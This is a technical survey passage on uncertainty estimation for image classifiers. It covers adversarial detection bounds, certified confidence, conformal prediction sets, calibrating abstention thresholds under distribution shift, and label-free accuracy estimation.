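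Two weakened versions of the evidential method support this reading. Without the term that keeps the evidence stable, accuracy under AutoAttack was below 1%, but the AUROC rose from 0.675 on clean images to 0.906 under attack. Another version, which compared class probabilities instead of log α, had an accuracy of only 37.6% under attack and an AUROC of 0.993. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a classifier with almost no robustness can score above 0.9.

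PGD made the ranking slightly worse for the WideResNet with standard training and Cutout (an augmentation that blanks out part of each picture), even though PGD doesn't target the ranking either. The AUGRC was 0.155 under PGD with 100 steps, compared with 0.122 under AutoAttack. PGD is normally the weaker attack, so accuracy under it should be at least the 52.1% measured under AutoAttack. In that case, an AUGRC of 0.155 implies an AUROC of at most 0.84, compared with 0.858 on clean images.

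### Why detection can hold at most twice as long

A system that may abstain can handle an attacked image by detecting that something is wrong, without finding the right label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that this is not much easier than classifying the image correctly, apart from a factor of two in the size of the perturbation.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. The first condition rules out detectors that reject everything.

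Given such a detector, we can build a classifier that never abstains and is right on every altered image within ε/2 of x. The classifier runs the detector on its input x̂ and, if the detector accepts x̂, returns the detector's label. If not, it searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

To see why the label is right, suppose that an attacker has moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2.

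- The search always finds something, because the original image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
- The search may find some other accepted image x′ instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector is robust at distance ε, so any image it accepts there has the right label.

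If the detector accepts x̂ immediately, its label is also correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. The classifier is therefore correct under any perturbation of size up to ε/2 on every image for which the detector is robust at distance ε. For example, if a detector is robust on 60% of images at ε = 8/255, the classifier is correct on at least 60% of images under any perturbation of size up to 4/255.

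Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender uses only the messages 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer message.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, a detector can search the images within ε/2 of the input and reject the input if any of them gets a different label. Suppose this detector wrongly accepted an image x̂ at distance ε from x. The classifier would have to give the midpoint between them the wrong label, because it is within ε/2 of x̂, and also the right label, because it is within ε/2 of x, which is impossible. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

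Under worst-case perturbations, detection can therefore stay reliable up to twice the distance that classification can. This limit compares the best possible detector with the best possible classifier, so a particular network with poor accuracy could still have uncertainty estimates that stay reliable more than twice as far as its classifications. The limit also doesn't apply to fog or blur, which are not worst-case changes and are usually much larger than ε, so a flat AUROC curve on ImageNet-C doesn't conflict with it.

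Tramèr's definition counts a rejected image as a success even when the classifier had labelled it correctly. A detector could therefore count as robust while rejecting every altered image and sending them all to human reviewers, which gives no protection against an attacker who wants to create false doubt.

### How strong is the limit if nobody can run the search?

The constructed classifier is far too slow to run. At ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so an exhaustive search would cover more than 10^2900 images. A search guided by gradients would be faster but could miss the accepted image. So a fast robust detector could in principle exist even if no fast robust classifier does.

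Tramèr doubts that this loophole helps much today. The construction uses the detector as it is and needs no more training data, and there is evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on 100% of their training images but fail on many new images. Nobody has shown how to use slow computation at test time to make classifiers much more robust. This argument rests on current experience, though, and a new method could overturn it.

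The proof can also be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and converted each claim at distance ε into a claim about a classifier at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector from 2019 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9 (the square root of the sum of squared changes). This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one had 30%.

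Many papers give only error rates for their detectors, so Tramèr used a cautious lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (ordinary error rate + false alarm rate + miss rate)

A 2021 detector had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% at a distance of 4.0, which gives at least 56%, while the best classifier at 2.0 had 10%. The same detector's claim for handwritten digits was even stranger, because it covered perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could therefore have replaced many of the images with real pictures of other digits.

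Most of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them, and researchers later broke several of the detectors with attacks that were. Classifiers have improved since then, but slowly relative to gaps of 45 points. Among the RobustBench models that Ledda and colleagues tested, the best model from 2021 reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and the best from 2023 reached 71.1%.

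The factor of two also appears in certified defences, whose robustness is proved for each image and doesn't depend on the choice of attack. Tramèr compares a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | – |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | – | 32% |

The detector does about as well at each distance as the classifier does at half that distance. At the same distance of 8/255, allowing abstention raised certified accuracy by only four points.

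### Guarantees for confidence

A similar calculation can give a certified bound on confidence. Certification software computes a range for each unit in the network that contains the unit's output for every image within ε, rather than trying particular attacks. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each logit. The ranges are guaranteed to include every possible value, but they are often much wider than necessary because the simplest version ignores how units rise and fall together.

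Suppose the software proves that no logit can move by more than ρ. The worst case for the predicted class is that its own logit falls by ρ and all the others rise by ρ, so

lowest possible odds = observed odds × e^(−2ρ)

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a confidence of p. With ρ = 0.5, a confidence of 0.90 has odds of 9, which could fall to 3.3 or rise to 24.5. The confidence is therefore certain to stay between 0.77 and 0.96. An operator who wants to accept only images whose original confidence was at least 0.90 has to raise the threshold to 0.96, and loses the unaltered images in between.

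Sournac and colleagues prove a related bound for the log α values in their evidential method, and show that a decision to accept or reject can't change if the uncertainty is further from the threshold than an attack can move it. Their training reduces this movement on training images, but it doesn't certify any limit for new ones. A certified confidence can still be a poor guide to correctness, because the bound only limits how far an attacker can move it.

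### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about correctness. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. (The literature calls this rate "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the share of images answered, so "hit rate" is clearer here.)

Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled images that the network didn't train on. The engineer records the probability the network gives to each image's correct label and takes the 900th highest as the cut-off t. For a new image, the system returns every label with a probability of at least t. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the probability of its correct label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The returned set therefore has a 90% chance of including the correct label however bad the network is, although a bad network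 returns larger sets.

An attacker can break this guarantee by pushing the correct label's probability below t. The system can restore the guarantee by computing an upper bound on each label's probability over all images within ε of the received one, then returning every label whose bound is at least t.

**Theorem.** For any attack of size at most ε, the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%.

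**Proof.** The original image is within ε of the received one, so the upper bound for the correct label is at least as high as that label's probability on the original image. That probability is at least t in 90% of cases, and in those cases the set contains the correct label.

Like Tramèr's construction, the proof relies on the original image being near the received one. But it needs only a bound, so nobody has to search the whole neighbourhood. Sournac and colleagues cite several robust versions of conformal prediction, including one by Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2026) that gets its bounds from software that verifies neural networks.

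Robust prediction sets are larger than ordinary ones. For the unclear penguin photograph, the probabilities are 0.66 for penguin, 0.24 for seal and 0.10 for beaver. With a cut-off of 0.20, the ordinary set contains penguin and seal. If an attacker can move each logit by up to 0.5, the upper bound on beaver's probability is 0.23, which is above the cut-off, so the robust set contains all three labels and gives the user no information.

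More generally, the robust system must include any label whose odds are at least e^(−2ρ) times the odds at the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.20 limits a set to five labels. With ρ = 0.5, the effective cut-off falls to 0.084 and the limit rises to eleven labels, and with ρ = 1 it rises to thirty. Loose certification raises the limit further, because the system has to use a larger ρ when a small one can't be proved.

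The theorem doesn't rule out an attacker enlarging the sets further, which is another way to create false doubt. It also doesn't cover images taken in fog or at a new hospital, which no longer come from the distribution used to set the cut-off.

A system can use the sets to decide when to abstain, answering only when the set has exactly one label. An answer is then wrong only if the set has missed the correct label, so at most 10% of all images can get a wrong answer, even under attack. The error rate among the images it answers can be much higher. If an attack causes the system to answer only 20% of images, up to half of those answers could be wrong.

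## How can uncertainty be used to protect a classifier in practice?

The main safeguard in practice is to have the classifier abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. That threshold is only as reliable as the labelled images used to set it. When conditions change, the operator usually needs new labels to reset it, and none of the extra signals researchers tested in 2026 removes that need.

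### The procedure

| Step | Effect of a distribution shift | Fresh labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tolerable error rate | None | No |
| Set the threshold on held-out labelled images | The guarantee no longer holds | Yes, to restore it |
| Decide what happens to rejected inputs | None, unless rejections exceed the reviewers' capacity | No |
| Watch the rejection rate | A change is a warning, but a steady rate is no proof of safety | No |
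| Reset the threshold | Becomes necessary | Usually |

Suppose a factory wants at most 5% of the classifier's answers to be wrong. An engineer could pick the lowest threshold at which fewer than 5% of the answers on held-out images are wrong, but a low error rate on a small set might be luck. It is safer to calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. If the classifier answers 59 held-out images and gets them all right, that probability is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the engineer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

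Engineers usually try many thresholds, and the more they try, the more likely one is to pass by luck. *ShiftGuard* corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among all 315 rules it compares (five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of labelled set). To pass, each rule then needs at least 171 answered images if there are no errors, or 220 if there is one error.

The classifier in that study, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, was wrong on 7.1% of test images when it never abstained. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% limit on the error rate, a threshold on entropy let it answer 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was well below the limit because the threshold has to be conservative to guarantee that limit. With 250 labelled images, the classifier answered only 70.8% of the test images.

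An error limit can hold on average while one type of patient or product has a much higher error rate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels it takes to certify each group separately. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying a single group takes 179 answered examples. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. The number rises sharply as the true rate gets closer to the limit, and at 9% each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

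In the *ShiftGuard* test, rejecting the 10% of images with the lowest softmax confidence removed 60% of the errors. Rejected inputs can go to a reviewer or a larger model, or the system can take another photograph or stop the machine. If fog triples the number of rejections, the reviewers fall behind, and lowering the confidence threshold to relieve them means abandoning the error limit. The operator should therefore decide in advance what to do when there are too many rejections.

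Computing the rejection rate requires no labels, so an operator can monitor it continuously. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, built an alarm to detect shifted data, chose its threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. An alarm based on softmax confidence had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

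A steady rejection rate is much weaker evidence that the classifier is still accurate, because confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, as happened with cloudy satellite images. The operator should therefore also have people check a random sample of the accepted answers. Suppose 2% of accepted answers are normally wrong and a shift raises this to 15%. A reviewer who checks 60 of them and raises an alarm at five or more errors has a 96% chance of noticing the shift, and a less than 1% chance of a false alarm under normal conditions.

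### Resetting the threshold after a shift

The guarantee behind a threshold, like that of conformal prediction, holds only for the distribution of the calibration data (the labelled examples used to set the threshold). *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser scanners, makes this point.

The operator can sometimes avoid labeling new images by reweighting the old ones. This works under covariate shift, where some kinds of image become more or less common but the chance that a given image belongs to a given class stays the same. Suppose 10% of the answered calibration images are foggy, and the classifier is wrong on 12% of its answers in fog and 2% in clear weather, for an average error rate of 3%. If half of the answered images in use are foggy, the operator counts each foggy calibration image five times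 and each clear one 0.56 times, which gives the correct new rate of 7%.

With these weights, though, 1,000 calibration images give an estimate only about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones would. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping them generally introduces bias. Reweighting also can't correct for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

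For shifts without a known structure, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that unlabelled inputs can show how the images have changed, but that certifying new thresholds requires labelled examples from the new conditions. A small set may be enough for a single threshold, since 59 correct answers in a row would support a 5% limit on the error rate.

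Rabanser and Papernot also recommend adapting the classifier itself, either by fine-tuning it on examples from the new conditions or by adjusting it during use. One such adjustment is to recompute the statistics that its layers use to normalise their inputs. Adapting the classifier can restore accuracy, which no threshold can do, but it also changes the confidences, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

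### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confidence can also give a rough estimate of how accurate a classifier is on a new batch of unlabelled images. If the confidences are calibrated, their average is the expected accuracy. For the ten photographs in the first section, this estimate would be 94%, but the actual accuracy is 60%.

Average thresholded confidence corrects for this using labelled images from the original conditions. The engineer sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of these images below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. Four of the ten photographs are misclassified, so the cut-off must leave four confidences below it, which puts it between 0.93 and 0.94. On a new batch, the share of images above the cut-off is the estimated accuracy. If seven of ten new photographs fall below it, the estimate is 30%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance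 Estimation* (2026) uses the same rule to set a cut-off on a different score.

Kalita and Singh tested both methods on CIFAR-10 images they had corrupted in six ways at five severities. Average thresholded confidence missed the true accuracy by a mean of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for average confidence.

A five-point error in the accuracy estimate matters if the operator uses the estimate to choose a new threshold. In the earlier model with a constant AUROC of 0.85, suppose the estimate is 80% and the true accuracy is 75%. A threshold chosen to limit wrong answers to 5% of those accepted would then let through 6.6%.

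The estimate fails when a shift changes the relationship between confidence and errors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) makes this point about both methods and adds that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs alone generally don't determine its true performance. Two hospitals could send identical-looking scans with different proportions of real tumours, and any method that uses only the scans would give both the same estimate.

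Average confidence can greatly underestimate a loss of accuracy. In the new-subtype experiments by Su and colleagues, it would have missed 19 points of a ResNet-50's 30-point loss. An attacker who lowers the confidences without changing the predictions can also make accuracy appear to fall when it hasn't.

A change in the mix of classes can also make these methods give wrong results. Networks trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident when they predict it and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Suppose 90% of a classifier's predictions are "healthy", with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.95, and 10% are "diseased", with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.78. The two errors cancel, so overall mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.933. At a clinic where half of the predictions are "diseased", mean confidence is 0.785 but accuracy is 0.865.

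Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present MOVAL, a tool that estimates a classifier's performance by combining several confidence scores and calibrating each class separately. It can estimate sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the classifier finds), which matters more than accuracy when a disease is rare. They report that MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods in real-world classification tasks. It needs labelled images from the original conditions but none from the new ones, so it can't detect a shift that leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged.

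### Does feature distance improve on confidence?

*ShiftGuard* tested whether a second signal would let a classifier classify more images under the same error limit. The signal was the distance between the network's internal features for an image and the centre of the predicted class, with each of the 512 features scaled by its normal variation. A logistic regression combined this distance with softmax confidence and entropy to predict the chance of an error.

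Combining entropy and distance gave an AUROC of 0.881, which was worse than entropy alone (0.923) but better than distance alone (0.822). The table shows coverage with the 5% limit.

| Labelled calibration images | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance alone | none | none | 62.0% |

With 250 labelled images, neither score that used distance had a threshold that could be certified, so the system would have rejected every image. A worse ranking puts more errors among the accepted images, and with a small calibration set, a threshold can be certified only if there are almost no such errors.

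The combination did worse than entropy mainly among the most confident predictions. When each score was used to accept the best 5,000 of 10,000 test images, entropy let through 8 errors and the combination let through 34. *ShiftGuard* suggests that most confidences are so close to 1 that a little noise from the distance can change their order, but this explanation is untested.

*ShiftGuard* used only clean images, one dataset and one training run. Distance might still help with unfamiliar images, but a safeguard should include it only if tests show that it improves the ranking.

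### Does a stable prediction deserve more trust?

Kalita and Singh tested a different signal, the Decision Consistency Framework. It alters each image slightly in six ways (a 2° rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression) and reruns the classifier on each version. The consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of versions that keep the original label, and 1 minus the mean change in confidence. If five of the six versions keep the label and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.87.

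On clean images, the score predicted whether the classifier was correct less well than softmax confidence did. For ordinary convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. The label changes only if the alteration moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two classes, so

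gap ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits

Softmax confidence already reflects the gap, so the six alterations can add information only if they move the logits of wrong predictions further than those of right ones with the same gap. On clean images, the size of the movement hardly separated right from wrong predictions with similar gaps (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

The four noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C were an exception, with the consistency score beating the gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Using blur as the only alteration raised the score's AUROC to 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise.

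Kalita and Singh then trained a model to combine stability with confidence. Across 19 corruptions, adding stability helped more when the classifier was more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88). But these results come from models trained on labelled examples of the same corruption they were tested on. With other training data, the gain on noise mostly disappeared.

| Training data for the combined model | Gain in AUROC on noise |
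|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

On blurred images, a combined model trained without blur was 0.046 worse than confidence alone. An operator who knows that a camera is producing noisy images could use the blur test without any training, but would have to stop using it if the problem was no longer noise.

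Averaging the predictions over extra copies of an image takes less compute than measuring how much those predictions disagree. On clean images, the mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run.

The consistency score also detected ordinary attacks that change the label. At ε = 2/255, it separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax confidence scored 0.37 because the attack gave the wrong class high confidence. Measuring how far the network's internal features moved under the same six alterations gave an AUROC of 0.91.

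An attacker who knew about the consistency score could make attacked images look more stable than clean ones by giving enough weight to stability. This cut the AUROC to 0.09 at ε = 4/255, but only 6% of the attacks then changed the label, compared with 98% before. With less weight on stability, 70% changed the label and the AUROC was 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack and make no claim of robustness. They also didn't test attacks that change the confidence without changing the label.

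### How much could the model be wrong before its answer changes?

Robustness quantification perturbs the learned model instead of the image, and measures how much the model's probability distribution can change before the prediction changes. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) applies it to generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability of classes and features, not only the probability of each class given the features.

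The simplest version replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with the most harmful alternative, one that puts all its probability on the second-best class together with the observed features. If Δ is the difference between the joint probabilities of the best and second-best classes, the two tie when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so

robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose a model chooses between two diseases, and a patient's features have a joint probability of 0.03 with one and 0.01 with the other. The model's confidence is 0.75 and its robustness is about 0.02. A second patient has rarer features, with joint probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001. The confidence is again 0.75, but the robustness is only 0.002, because the model has seen few similar patients and a much smaller error could change its answer.

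A more refined version perturbs each of the model's parameters separately. Detavernier and De Bock compared this robustness measure with six uncertainty measures on 14 small tables of data, such as medical and credit records, using a simple classifier called naive Bayes. Robustness had the highest area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is equivalent to AUAC, on six tables. When they trained on only 50 examples and corrupted 20% of the feature values in them, it had the highest area on nine. Since all the measures ranked the same classifier's predictions, differences in classifier accuracy can't explain this result.

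Combining the robustness and uncertainty rankings often improved results, though the best weighting varied widely between tables. A follow-up on 11 datasets, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), found that two other ways of perturbing the parameters worked about as well as the original and were competitive with uncertainty. It did not test distribution shift. None of the robustness measures requires retraining the classifier, whereas ensembles do.

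The method needs no data from the new conditions because it measures how much change a prediction could tolerate, without estimating how much has occurred. It isn't yet available for image networks. Detavernier and De Bock describe extending it to them as a promising next step, but their current methods require discrete features and a generative model.

### Recalibration that fades with distance

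Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, make the correction depend on how far an image is from the training data. They measure its Mahalanobis distance in several layers of the network and convert it to a trust weight T between 0 and 1, which can only fall as the distance grows. The new logits are

T × (the network's rescaled logits) + (1 − T) × (average logits on the training data)

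With two classes, a logit gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. If T is 0.5 and the average logits are equal, the gap shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88. TrustMix also treats the logits as uncertain, which changes the probabilities further.

TrustMix can learn from ordinary labelled images how fast trust should fall with distance from the average, because some of these images are already further from it than others. Removing the most distant images from this set usually harmed performance under shift more than removing the same number at random.

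Ziomek and colleagues tested it on images at corruption severity 5, which played no part in the fitting.

| ECE | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The networks were a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 and a Vision Transformer for ImageNet. On ImageNet, temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but worsened it on corrupted ones, as in the earlier experiments with networks that start out underconfident. TrustMix did well on both, although its advantage over no recalibration on corrupted images is within the statistical uncertainty. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its lead over temperature scaling is also within the uncertainty, and confidence and accuracy differ by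 an average of 19 points, which is far too much for a user to read the confidences as probabilities.

TrustMix can substantially change how images rank by confidence, unlike a single temperature, because two images with the same logits can have different distances. Ziomek and colleagues report no AUROC for correctness prediction, so it is unknown whether this improves abstention. TrustMix also depends on the distance rising when the classifier fails. For example, trust stays high if an unfamiliar breed of dog is close to familiar breeds in feature space.

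### Costs and evidence compared

| Method | Extra computation per image | Labelled data, apart from setting the threshold | Were the test shifts new to the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | Almost none | None | Depends on the study |
| Distance combined with confidence | Very little | 2,000 images | No shifts tested |
| Consistency score | Six more runs | None alone; corrupted images if combined with confidence | Yes, and the gain then disappeared |
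| Robustness quantification | A small optimisation | None | Yes, but only on tables of data |
| TrustMix | A distance and a very small network | Ordinary images (25,000 for ImageNet) | Yes |

Plain confidence or entropy is the sensible starting point. TrustMix has the best evidence on new image corruptions, but that evidence is about calibration, so it is more useful for interpreting confidences as probabilities than for only ranking predictions.

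### Which safeguard suits which threat?

For visible degradation such as fog or a dirty lens, an operator can reject predictions below a confidence threshold and watch the rejection rate. The labelled calibration set should include each kind of damage the operator expects, at several strengths, because confidence scores that help identify errors under blur may not do so under cloud. If accuracy falls too far for ranking predictions by confidence to help, the operator has to clean the lens or retrain the classifier.

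Unfamiliar content, such as a new product or patient group, is harder to handle because the network's confidence may barely change. Random checks of accepted answers are the main protection, since they don't depend on the network's scores. A distance-based detector may also help, particularly with a pretrained network, but the operator should test it on classes or subtypes withheld from training. Once the checks reveal a problem, the system should send that kind of input to people until there are enough labels to set a new threshold.

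Neither a confidence threshold nor a steady rejection rate is reliable against a deliberate attacker. The operator should start with a network trained to resist attacks and test the whole safeguard, including its confidence scores, against an attacker who knows how it works. A consistency check can catch attackers who don't know about it. Hiding the scores from users also helps, as does using a separate checking model that outsiders can't query. A person should review any input for which a wrong answer could cause serious harm, however confident the classifier is.
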